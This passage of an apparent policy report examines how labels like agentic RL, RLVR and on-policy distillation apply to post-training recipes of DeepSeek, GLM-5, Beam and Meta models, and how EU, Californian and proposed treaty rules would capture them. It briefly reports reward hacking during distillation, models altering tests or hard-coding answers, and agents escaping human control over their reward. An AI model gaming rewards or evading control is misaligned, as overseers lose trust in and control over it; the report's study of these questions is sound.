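| Code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General | 4,417 | Artificial | Generated by models |

These add up to 85,267 tasks, of which search makes up 59%. "Real" means that the model used working tools, such as a web search service or a programming notebook. For the general tasks, an AI agent built 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own database and tools. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. It looks up hotels, restaurants and sights by calling functions, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city. The plan must meet certain conditions, such as a lower cap on meal spending if the hotel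 is expensive. A program then checks the itinerary.

All four groups satisfy the returned-information test. People would be most likely to dispute the code interpreter tasks, because the model uses a notebook to work on problems in mathematics, logic and data science. These tasks resemble the median problem in which the model ran its function partway through its reasoning. DeepSeek counts them as agent tasks.

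The type of reward doesn't reliably distinguish agent tasks from other tasks. In its general account of the stage, *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, a generative reward model grades each answer against a rubric for that prompt. But the search tasks included some requests from DeepSeek's existing helpfulness data, and a generative reward model also graded those answers by rubric. A search agent in this stage could therefore receive either kind of reward.

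The algorithm's name is also slightly imprecise, because DeepSeek's formula for the advantage only subtracts the group's average reward, as some variants of GRPO do.

### Four true descriptions of the same stage

Suppose a form asked DeepSeek to describe this stage in one sentence. Each of the following sentences would be true.

| Label | One-sentence description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
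| Alignment training | We used reinforcement learning to improve answers to general requests, with a reward model grading them against written criteria. | The mathematics and programming, and all the agent tasks that rules checked |
| RLVR | We used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a fixed rule could check. | The answers graded by rubric, and whether the rule checked one answer or a long session with tools |
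| Reasoning RL | We used reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning in fields such as mathematics and programming. | The general requests, and the tools that the model used in other tasks |
| Agentic RL | We used reinforcement learning on about 85,000 tasks in which the model used tools and saw the results. | The reasoning problems without tools, and the general requests |

The sentences are consistent because each describes only part of the stage. But a reader will usually take a one-sentence description to cover the whole stage. Someone who read any of the first three would have no reason to suspect that the model had practiced searching the web 50,000 times. Only the fourth answers the regulator's question, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the model had learned to answer ordinary requests.

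"GRPO" would be the one label that applied to every rollout, but it is also the least informative.

A form could instead require developers to name the main kind of training, but their answer would depend on what they counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stage had 300,000 other prompts besides the 85,000 agent tasks, and that an agent session averaged 40,000 tokens and any other response 8,000. The agent tasks would be 22% of the prompts but 59% of the tokens, so the developer could accurately call the stage either mainly agentic or mainly non-agentic. This choice would not arise if the question were whether the model received results to act on during any rollout.

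Each model also needs its own description. Alongside the main DeepSeek-V3.2 model, DeepSeek released a variant called V3.2-Speciale, which was trained only on reasoning data and with a weaker length penalty. The reasoning RL sentence describes the variant's reinforcement learning fairly well, but a single description for "DeepSeek-V3.2" would be wrong about one of the two models.

### Distillation from ten specialists in DeepSeek-V4

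For its next main model, DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company still first trained specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with SFT and then GRPO. More than ten specialists then served as teachers for a single final student model.

DeepSeek says it chose this method because the method largely avoids the performance loss that developers often see when they mix reinforcement learning tasks or average the weights of several models. It had given a similar reason for adopting the mixed stage in V3.2, and it now prefers this method as a solution to the same problem.

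The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$th of $N$ experts, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that expert. The student generates the text on which the divergence is measured, and it learns from the expert that suits the task, such as the mathematics expert for a mathematics problem. RLHF uses the same kind of divergence to keep a model near its starting point. Here it pulls the model toward a teacher, and the loss contains no reward for getting the task right.

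### How a teacher's probabilities become an advantage

Although the loss has no reward, a developer can minimize it with reinforcement learning code. Consider a single position in the student's text. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the student gives to token $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that the teacher gives to it. The divergence at that position is

$$D=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

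Changing the student's weights changes both the $\pi(a)$ in front and the one inside the logarithm. The second change contributes $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$ then gives

$$-\nabla D=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}\;\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE formula with $\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$ in place of the advantage. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* and use it with PPO's clipping. A developer can keep the software that generates rollouts and updates the model, and replace each token's advantage with the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The trainer treats that number as a constant, like an ordinary advantage. The update makes a token more probable if the teacher assigned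 it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable if the teacher assigned it a lower one.

Suppose the student gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The advantages are −0.69, +0.69 and 0. Weighted by how often the student writes each word, they average −0.21, which is the divergence with its sign reversed. But training uses only the word the student wrote, so the advantage each time is −0.69, +0.69 or 0. Its standard deviation is 0.62, about three times the size of the average.

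DeepSeek reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so *DeepSeek-V4* instead describes comparing the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary at every position. In the example, the trainer would lower the first word's probability and raise the second's on every visit, whichever word the student wrote.

The full comparison also gives more guidance. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a negative advantage discourages one token without identifying a better one. The update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student writes the first word in the example, the second word's score rises three times as much as the third's because the student already gave it three times the probability. The score of a word that the teacher strongly favored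 but the student almost never wrote would rise very little.

The drawback is that storing the teacher's score for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000, at every position would take too much space. DeepSeek's software instead stores the teacher's last internal state and recalculates the scores when the trainer needs them.

This choice affects how the stage looks in code. With the usual estimate, distillation uses the same loss function as GRPO and computes an advantage for each token. With full-vocabulary matching, the code looks much more like supervised training on soft targets. Both methods aim to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's on the student's own text, so the difference in code is a poor reason to label them differently.

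### What the student takes from the teacher's training

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an expert model in agent tasks, then trained the final V4 model to match this expert and other teachers. It can therefore truthfully call V4's final stage distillation. It can say that it didn't train the model with agentic RL only if "the model" excludes the teachers.

There is good evidence that a student can gain much of the effect of reinforcement learning in this way. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used a teacher that another group had made by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student was a copy of the same model from before that training. On recent AIME problems, the student improved from 20.9% to 37.1%, while the teacher scored 39.3%. The student gained 88% of the teacher's advantage without receiving any reward for correct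 answers.

Cui and colleagues also found that distillation can fail in the way reinforcement learning does. When they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach a smaller base model, the training loss converged normally, but 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never generated such text itself, but it assigned high probabilities to the student's long, repetitive passages, so the student learned to produce more of them. They call this reward hacking, with the teacher acting as an implicit reward model. Leaving out the answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by about three points.

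The mathematics allows on-policy distillation to be classified and declared as reinforcement learning, but doing so would make the category less useful. The teacher uses its probabilities to score each token as soon as the student writes it. If opening a file early in a session leads to a successful repair, the success adds nothing to the score for opening the file. The student learns to open it only if the teacher already favors doing so. For someone who shares Cohen and colleagues' concern about systems that learn to pursue reward over a long period, the important learning took place in the teacher, and the student copied the result.

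A student model trained by distillation may copy its teacher imperfectly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by distillation from one or several teachers (*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, 2026). On mathematics benchmarks close to the training data, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' average scores. On harder benchmarks, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. When a task required two separately taught skills, such as coding and handling long documents, students with several teachers scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

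Part of the result on harder benchmarks comes from how the researchers sorted the benchmarks. They classed a benchmark as close to the training data if all three teachers trained with reinforcement learning had kept at least 97% of the original score on it, so the "harder" group was bound to contain tests on which some teacher had become worse. The drop in the students' scores is more convincing in another experiment, where the student ended up 3.7% below its own starting point even though its teacher was a larger model that was better than the student on those tests.

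The same work gives some support to DeepSeek's change of method. Mixed reinforcement learning lowered scores on the harder mathematics tests by an average of 15.7 points, and distillation from several teachers lowered them by 11.2. These were small models with narrow training data, so the figures may not apply to a model like V4. They suggest that a student reliably learns the skills it practices under a teacher, but may or may not pick up other effects of the teacher's training. A regulator who cares about agentic skills would therefore have good reason to ask about the teachers.

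### Distillation while using tools

Agentic distillation raises a further problem, because the student can act in an environment while it learns from the teacher. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds artificial workplaces for training agents, compares two training methods. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a model on recorded sessions and then applies GRPO with a reward for the outcome. In the second, a student starts from the model as it was before this agent training. It carries out tasks itself and learns from a teacher of the same size that has already been through the fine-tuning alone or both stages. The second method is meant to teach the student the agentic skills while preserving more of its other abilities.

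The student's sessions in the second method satisfy the returned-information test, but the student receives no reward for finishing the task. If a rule defined agentic training as reinforcement learning with returned information, it would cover this stage only if the regulator accepted the teacher's probabilities as a reward. If the teacher had received only SFT, neither model's agent training would have used an outcome reward.

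Song and Zheng suggest describing such methods more clearly by separating the situations the student encounters, the information used to guide it, and the update that follows. For an agent, the situations include tool results and whatever the model can still see of its earlier work. A developer using the second method could then give readers more information than the label "distillation" or "reinforcement learning" does, by reporting that the student encountered live tool results, that a teacher's probabilities guided it, and that the update reduced the divergence between student and teacher.

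### GLM-5's three reinforcement learning stages

Other developers have kept agentic RL as a separate stage. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes SFT followed by Reasoning RL, Agentic RL, General RL and a final round of distillation. This separation appears to be what a declaration form would need.

| Stage | Tasks | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | Mathematics, science, code, and problems solved with tools | A right-or-wrong verdict from a judge model or other checker |
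| Agentic RL | Software repair, command-line work and web search | Checks in executable environments and on search answers |
| General RL | Writing, translation, role-playing and answering questions | Rules and two kinds of reward model |
| Cross-stage distillation | Prompts from earlier training | Probabilities from earlier versions of the model |

However, the names don't follow the returned-information test. Reasoning RL covers four fields in roughly equal proportions, including "tool-integrated reasoning", in which the model uses external tools to answer mathematics and science questions. About a quarter of the stage may therefore have given the model new information during its rollouts. DeepSeek put very similar work, its code interpreter tasks, under agents. If both companies filled in a form using their own category names, they would give different answers for the same kind of training.

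"General RL" has also changed meaning. For Qwen3, it included multi-turn tool use with real execution. For GLM-5, it mostly concerns correctness, tone and quality in ordinary requests, and Z.ai added answers written by human experts to make the model's style less artificial. A regulator couldn't assume that the name means the same thing in different companies' reports.

The final distillation stage restores skills that GLM-5 lost during earlier stages, using the final checkpoints from those stages as teachers. Z.ai uses the simpler estimate that DeepSeek rejected, with the loss function from Reasoning RL. Because the teacher supplies the comparison, the trainer no longer needs several rollouts for each prompt, so Z.ai reduces the GRPO group size from 32 to 1. Judged only by its configuration files, this stage would look like a GRPO run with an unusual group size.

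*LoongSage* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, notes that SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation increasingly run on the same infrastructure. The methods differ in where the guidance comes from and in whether the model generates text during training. Z.ai likewise runs its reasoning, agentic and general stages and its distillation on one system, with separate rollout code for each kind of task.

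GLM-5's supervised stage also complicates one sign of agentic training, which is masked text between a model's outputs. Such text usually comes from an environment, but in GLM-5's examples some of it is the agent's own writing. The examples include sessions from coding and search agents, and Z.ai leaves the agents' mistakes in but masks them out of the loss, so that the model can learn to correct an error without learning to make it. An inspector would need to know why the developer masked each passage.

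### An "agentic" run with a long stretch of mathematics

GLM-5's reasoning stage contains some agentic training, whereas Beam, an open model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, had reasoning tasks in its agentic training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an "agentic expert" and an alignment expert, which Reflection merged by on-policy distillation. The agentic expert's reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Its tasks included mathematics, science and competitive programming as well as software engineering, command-line work and web search.

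For about a quarter of the run, Reflection used only mathematics, science and competitive programming tasks. If those tasks called for single answers, as their names suggest, that part was ordinary reasoning RL, although the run's name includes "agentic". The next 13% of the run used only software engineering tasks.

The model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through the run, although Reflection hadn't yet included any search or browsing tasks. Reflection presents this as evidence of generalization. The model also trained on software engineering during that period, so the gain is not clear evidence that reasoning training makes better agents. Still, it means a list of training tasks would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

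Beam's rewards don't fit "verifiable" perfectly either, because credit for correctness in software and command-line tasks also depended on an AI judge. A solution first had to pass an automatic check. The judge then looked for signs of cheating, such as altered tests or answers written directly into the code, and a solution it objected to got no credit for correctness.

### Rewards that disappear from the data

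Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) again uses a single mixed stage of reinforcement learning. Meta built the model to act as an agent and post-trained it with SFT, on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark model, and then "Multi-objective RL", which covers reasoning, agentic tasks and RLHF together. Because Meta lists these three objectives, a reader can tell that agentic training took place. Unlike DeepSeek, Meta put distillation before the final reinforcement learning, because it found that this order improved the results of the reinforcement learning.

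Meta also collected sessions from Muse Spark's own reinforcement learning and RLHF runs. It kept those with a reward above a threshold, favored later ones, and converted them into ordinary training conversations that included the tool calls and results. While cleaning the data, it removed the rewards and the graders' comments, which weren't needed to train the new model.

This is filtered fine-tuning on another model's successes. The resulting examples look like any other recorded sessions, so a regulator who received only the dataset couldn't tell that they were selected using a reward. Meta describes the selection in its account of how it made the dataset. A regulator asking about training data would therefore need to ask where agent sessions came from and how the developer chose them.

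For each recipe, the following table shows where reinforcement learning on agent tasks took place and what came last.

| Model | Which model had RL on agent tasks | Name of that training | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | – | RL with mixed rewards |
| Qwen3, largest models | The released model | General RL | General RL |
| Qwen3, smaller models | The teacher | General RL | On-policy distillation |
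| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists and the released model | Specialist and mixed RL | Mixed RL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists | Specialist training | On-policy distillation |
| GLM-5 | Earlier checkpoints of the same model | Agentic RL, and part of Reasoning RL | On-policy distillation |
| Beam | A specialist | Agentic expert | On-policy distillation |
| Muse Glimmer | The released model | Multi-objective RL | Multi-objective RL |

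Seven recipes include agentic RL, but only GLM-5 and Beam have a stage with "agentic" in its name. Four of the seven end with distillation, so classifying recipes by their last stage alone would label those four as distillation.

Some combinations of specialists involve even less training at the end. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes how the developers combined specialists in different fields, partly by merging their data and partly by merging the models. Merging models means calculating new weights from the specialists' weights. This step has no rollouts, reward or loss function, so none of the training labels applies to it, even when the weights come from a specialist trained as an agent.

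## How current laws and proposed agreements describe training

The main texts leave stage names such as "General RL" to the developer, though a law could define them. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must document, and the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* turns that list into fields to fill in. California's SB 53 counts the compute that went into a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which inspectors would examine large training runs before they start. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues to ban capable long-term planning agents comes closest to regulating a kind of training.

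None of these texts uses RLHF, DPO, RLVR or agentic RL as a legal category. Those that mention reinforcement learning treat it as a single category. The last column of the table shows what information a developer would have to supply about a stage that mixes several kinds of reinforcement learning, such as the final training stage of DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Text | Status | Terms for later training | What a developer would supply for a mixed stage |
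|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | In force | "Alignment and fine-tuning" | A description of the techniques and of what the model is designed to optimize for |
| Model Documentation Form | Voluntary | Training on human preferences, in an example | A share of about 400 words on the whole training process |
| SB 53 | In force | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The stage's compute, as part of the total that decides whether the law applies |
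| Scher and colleagues | Proposed | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and curriculum training | Code, data and a compute estimate, before a large run begins |
| Cohen and colleagues | Proposed | Long-term planning agents | Whether the developer designed the system to plan over a long period |

### What the EU's form would reveal

Annex XI requires providers to describe their "training methodologies and techniques", their main design choices and the reasons for those choices. This is broad enough to cover everything from SFT to agentic RL. A regulator could argue that a provider who leaves out tens of thousands of tool-using tasks has not described its techniques. But the provider could reply that it did name its technique, "reinforcement learning". Recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission (2025) quoted when it consulted on guidelines for these models, supports the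 provider's reading. It lists "self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning" as examples of training methods without subdividing them.

The Annex also requires the provider to state "what the model is designed to optimise for". A provider could truthfully answer "expected reward", since every reinforcement learning stage mathematically optimizes that. It could also name what earns the reward, such as passing hidden tests, or the purpose, such as helping programmers. A reader couldn't tell from any of these answers whether the model acted and saw results during training. BIRD-RL's single-answer and agentic stages, for instance, had the same reward.

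The form is more concrete. In its worked example, the developer first trains a model to predict the next word, then post-trains it "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to align it with human values and make it more useful. An epoch is one pass through a dataset, so the second step sounds like basic DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The example fits the common training recipes of 2024 well but is a poor match for those of 2026.

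A provider that matched the official example's level of detail could fairly summarize DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed stage in one sentence: "The model is then trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, its use of tools and the quality of its answers." If the provider left out "its use of tools", the sentence would still be as detailed as the example, and no reader could tell that anything was missing.

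Other fields could bring agentic training to light indirectly:

- **Synthetic data.** The provider must describe the models and methods it used to generate such data. A provider that fine-tuned its model on another model's tool sessions would have a natural place to say so.
- **Number of data points.** The provider chooses and defines the unit. For DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks, it could report 85,267 prompts or the much larger number of rollouts.
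- **Model dependencies.** The provider lists any general-purpose model already on the market that it modified. A specialist that a company trained as an agent and never released would not appear, even if it taught the final model.
- **Suitable systems.** The form gives "autonomous systems" as an example of what others might build with the model. This is its clearest reference to agents, and it concerns use, not training.

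Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, even companies that sign the code can skip the form, as long as they document the same information. They must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The training description is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive it only on request. The form gives companies that build products on the model no right to see the description, although they might be the ones turning the model into an agent.

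The same chapter also commits signatories to giving the AI Office additional information that it needs for its tasks. This already gives the Office a legal way to ask a provider directly whether the model received tool results during training, although the EU has not written that question and the Office would have to show why it needed to know.

### Why compute totals hide the method

Compute is easier to define than a training method, and lawmakers have mostly relied on it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This counting rule includes reinforcement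 learning in the total but does not require developers to report it separately.

The EU's guidelines also add up computing across training stages. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count all computing that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that basis, an operation counts the same whether it is used to train a model to predict the next word or to operate a computer.

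New York's RAISE Act treated distillation differently from other training methods, at least at first. The version that the legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, also covered models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, above a certain cost. This would have covered student models whose own training was fairly cheap. But coverage depended on the teacher model's size, so a teacher trained only on mathematics would have counted just as much as one trained to act as an agent.

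Counting compute can leave extensive training undocumented when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. The *RLHF Book* estimates that post-training took about 5% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, so a separate company that did all of that post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have fallen far below the threshold. A company could likewise train a chat model extensively as an agent without having to document that training under these rules.

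The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many companies that make small adjustments. This is sensible if the risk grows with compute, but less so if a regulator thinks a small amount of one kind of training can change what a model is for.

### A treaty that would read the code

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress toward AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Their draft agreement defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. It separates pre-training from post-training by their order, so reinforcement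 learning counts as pre-training if it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks.

| Compute used | Training run | Post-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report | No report |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report and approval | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The lower ceiling for post-training is meant mainly for models that already exist, according to the draft's commentary. Developers have released the weights of many large models, so a treaty can't recall them, but it can stop anyone from changing them substantially. The article itself prohibits "any" post-training run above the ceiling, which would matter to a developer that trained a new, permitted model and then wanted to run a long reinforcement learning stage.

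Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating the text takes roughly two more. A model with 32 billion parameters could therefore learn from about 39 billion tokens, or nearly a million agent sessions of 40,000 tokens each, before its developer had to report anything. Scher and colleagues' threshold would be a poor trigger for a rule meant to identify models that have had agentic training, though they may be right that such a run would not bring superintelligence closer.

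For runs above the threshold, the draft would give inspectors most of what they need to classify the training. The developer must supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run, and the treaty's technical body can request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, during the run. Inspectors can search the code for the loop that carries out tool calls and the mask that excludes the results of those calls from the loss.

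The requirement to supply all the data in advance suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning. Before a reinforcement learning run, the developer has the prompts, the environments and the code that calculates the reward, but the rollouts don't exist yet. An inspector would have to return once they do to find out whether the model had used its tools for one turn or forty.

The "AI Technique Whitelist" is the provision most like a rule about kinds of training. Runs above the reporting threshold may use only techniques on this list, which the technical body would write and could change. Whether the list could distinguish agentic training from other kinds depends on how specific its entries were. An entry for GRPO would permit both a run on arithmetic questions and a run on forty-turn repair sessions, while an entry for "GRPO on single responses" would permit only the first. The draft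 gives no sample entries, so it leaves open whether the list would make this distinction.

The whitelist is also not essential to the proposal, since another version of the same article, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same thresholds but no whitelist. In that version, a run can go ahead after 30 days if the international agency has neither responded nor asked for more time.

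A separate article restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems if the improvement would significantly increase their capabilities or greatly reduce the compute they need. This could cover both an algorithm that assigns credit to individual turns and an improved loss for preference optimization. The draft permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The restriction therefore depends on how much a method would improve general-purpose systems, regardless of the type of training.

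### Regulating systems that plan over a long period

Cohen and colleagues start from the incentives that training creates. The Center for AI Policy quoted their definition in a 2024 interview with Cohen. It covers an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen called long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example in current research.

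Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because the concern is that an agent will remove people's control over its reward. Improving an imitator only makes it resemble people more closely. It might need superhuman ability to predict a person's next word, but the text it produced would be no more effective than the person's.

This distinction is principled, but most current models fall on both sides of it. Cohen said that a chatbot with any RLHF is technically a reinforcement learner, though a weak one whose strength comes from imitating human text. He called the combination "a kind of unholy hybrid". A law that covered all reinforcement learners would therefore include nearly every chatbot. The definition relies on the words "long time horizon" to exclude them, but it doesn't specify a minimum length.

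The horizon also differs from the number of turns. A model that runs one calculation partway through a mathematics problem receives new information, but its goal extends no further than the answer. Cohen has also proposed a system called Boxed Myopic AI, which could act over many turns with a narrow horizon. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, nothing that happens there can change its reward. So a rule based on Cohen's concern might allow some agents that act over many turns.

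Today's coding agents resemble the boxed agent in that training usually rewards them only for the current session. A developer could therefore argue that its agent has a short horizon. That argument gets weaker as sessions grow from minutes to days, and, unlike the boxed agent, a released coding agent works outside any sealed room. But the developer's point about the definition would still be reasonable, and a regulator would need a number or a test to answer it.

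Cohen's reason for exempting imitators is that they imitate humans. "Pure imitation" would also accurately describe the training of a model fine-tuned on recorded sessions from an agent that learned by reinforcement learning. But that model imitates something trained to maximize reward, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to it.

When the interviewer asked how to draw the boundary in practice, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the resources and training regime needed to produce them. The only specific indicator he discussed was compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) observes that this is also true of the written proposal. Cohen and colleagues define their class by how a system chooses its actions, but would identify its dangerous members mainly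 by size.

Osogami would avoid the problem by limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, regardless of how its developer trained it. In the simplest version, if sequences of up to 99 actions have proved very low-risk in practice, agents may take 100. An agent's actions are easier to observe than its horizon, and the rule would not need a declaration about training, except as a hint about which agents are likely to attempt long sequences.

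### Checking a declared run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how one country could confirm another's account of its training. It divides the task into checking that declared uses of chips match what the developer says and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A rule requiring developers to declare which kinds of training they do would mostly need the first check.

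A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the code and data. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the updates from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe rerunning samples of declared work in this way, in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They consider such a facility "a tall order" between rival states.

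The method suits pre-training, SFT and basic DPO because all the data exist before the updates begin. In reinforcement learning, the current version of the model generates the data for each update. To repeat the whole process, the verifier would have to reproduce the model's random choices and the environment's responses. The verifier can reset a sandbox to its earlier state, but a live search engine may return different results a month later. Small numerical differences can also change which word the model picks, and the rest of the rollout may then differ. This unpredictability in generated text is one of the implementation problems that Baker and colleagues address.

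A verifier could instead use stored rollouts and repeat only the updates. If the result matched the next checkpoint, that would be good evidence that the model had learned from those texts, with those rewards and masks. For a declaration rule, this might be enough to show that tool results appeared between the model's outputs, but it would not show where they came from. The same text could record a live session or a copy of an old one, so the verifier would need the environment's own logs to tell whether the model had been acting. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

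Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably find it difficult to classify a chip's work from external measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it, though it would be easier if they could see the code for a time. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the updates that large training runs exchange.

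That would help separate pre-training from serving customers, the distinction their report concentrates on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise calls for monitoring that can distinguish training from inference, which ordinarily means running a finished model. Reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model generates its rollouts by inference. Chips generating rollouts do much the same work as chips answering customers, and a long proof can look much like a long coding session. Power and bandwidth measurements might therefore reveal a reinforcement learning run, but they are unlikely to show whether a search engine supplied part of the text.

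These methods are also designed for a harder problem than a domestic regulator would normally face. Baker and colleagues consider states that run thousands of chips for months and are determined to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often replace advanced technology. A regulator with legal authority over a company could require it to keep a sample of rollouts, environment logs and configuration files. It could also interview the engineers who ran the training, who would know whether their model had used tools. Both groups of researchers regard interviews and whistleblower programs as well established.

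## Definitions a declaration rule could use, tested on hard cases

A regulator can use stored rollouts and interviews to learn what happened in training, but a rule still has to specify what developers must declare. Engineers who fill in the form use words such as "agentic" and "turn" in several senses, so a definition can fail even if everyone answers honestly.

### What a usable definition needs

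Legal definitions of AI itself have a poor record. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analyzed 100 of them from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a sundial as AI, and another third had no definition.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws six requirements from EU and US law. A definition should leave out cases that don't need regulating and include those that do. It should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. For a declaration rule, most of this comes down to four questions:

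- Does the definition cover the training it is aimed at?
- Does it spare other training?
- Would two honest readers with the same facts give the same answer?
- Can the developer answer from records that exist?

The first two questions depend on the regulator's aim. Suppose the aim is to find out whether a model learned from acting and seeing the results, either through its own practice or by copying a model that had practiced. A regulator with another aim would judge some cases differently. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule serves its policy goal. An overly broad definition does less harm in a declaration rule than in a ban, because a developer covered by mistake only has to fill in a form.

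Few definitions do well on all four questions. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the problem with three possible rules for retiring airline pilots. The first retires every pilot at 60, which everyone understands, but it grounds many good pilots. The second grounds any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. It seems closest to the purpose, but people will interpret it differently. The third uses tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, which may sort pilots accurately but are laborious to use.

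A drafter writing about agentic training has similar options. A list of algorithms would work like the age limit. The agentic RL survey by Zhang and colleagues has a definition closer to the risk standard, training that gives models autonomous abilities such as planning, tool use and self-reflection. This conveys the idea well, but an engineer couldn't look up in a log whether a particular run met the definition. A list of facts about each run would work like the tables.

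Diver also suggests that drafters compare rules by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who would have to follow them. The share of answers that match the drafter's intention measures how well a rule fits its purpose, agreement among the respondents measures its clarity, and the time they take measures how easy it is to use. Suppose 20 engineers classify mathematics training with a code interpreter, and 12 call it agentic while 8 don't. Two of them picked at random would agree only 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Diver considers such measurements expensive substitutes for what a drafter wants to know, but a trial with a few well-chosen cases would cost a regulator little.

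### Eight cases and six definitions

These eight cases would make a reasonable trial:

- **RLHF on single replies.** PPO trains a chatbot, and a preference model scores each reply.
- **DPO on checked mathematics.** The pairs consist of a correct and an incorrect solution, which an answer checker has labeled.
- **Text-only GRPO on mathematics.** The model writes one solution, and a program checks the answer.
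- **GRPO with an interpreter.** The problems and checker are the same, but the model can run code partway through and read the output.
- **Code tests run only for reward.** The model writes a program and stops. Software then runs the tests, and GRPO uses the result.
- **DPO on recorded agent sessions.** An earlier version of the model searched the web, and the developer pairs its better and worse sessions.
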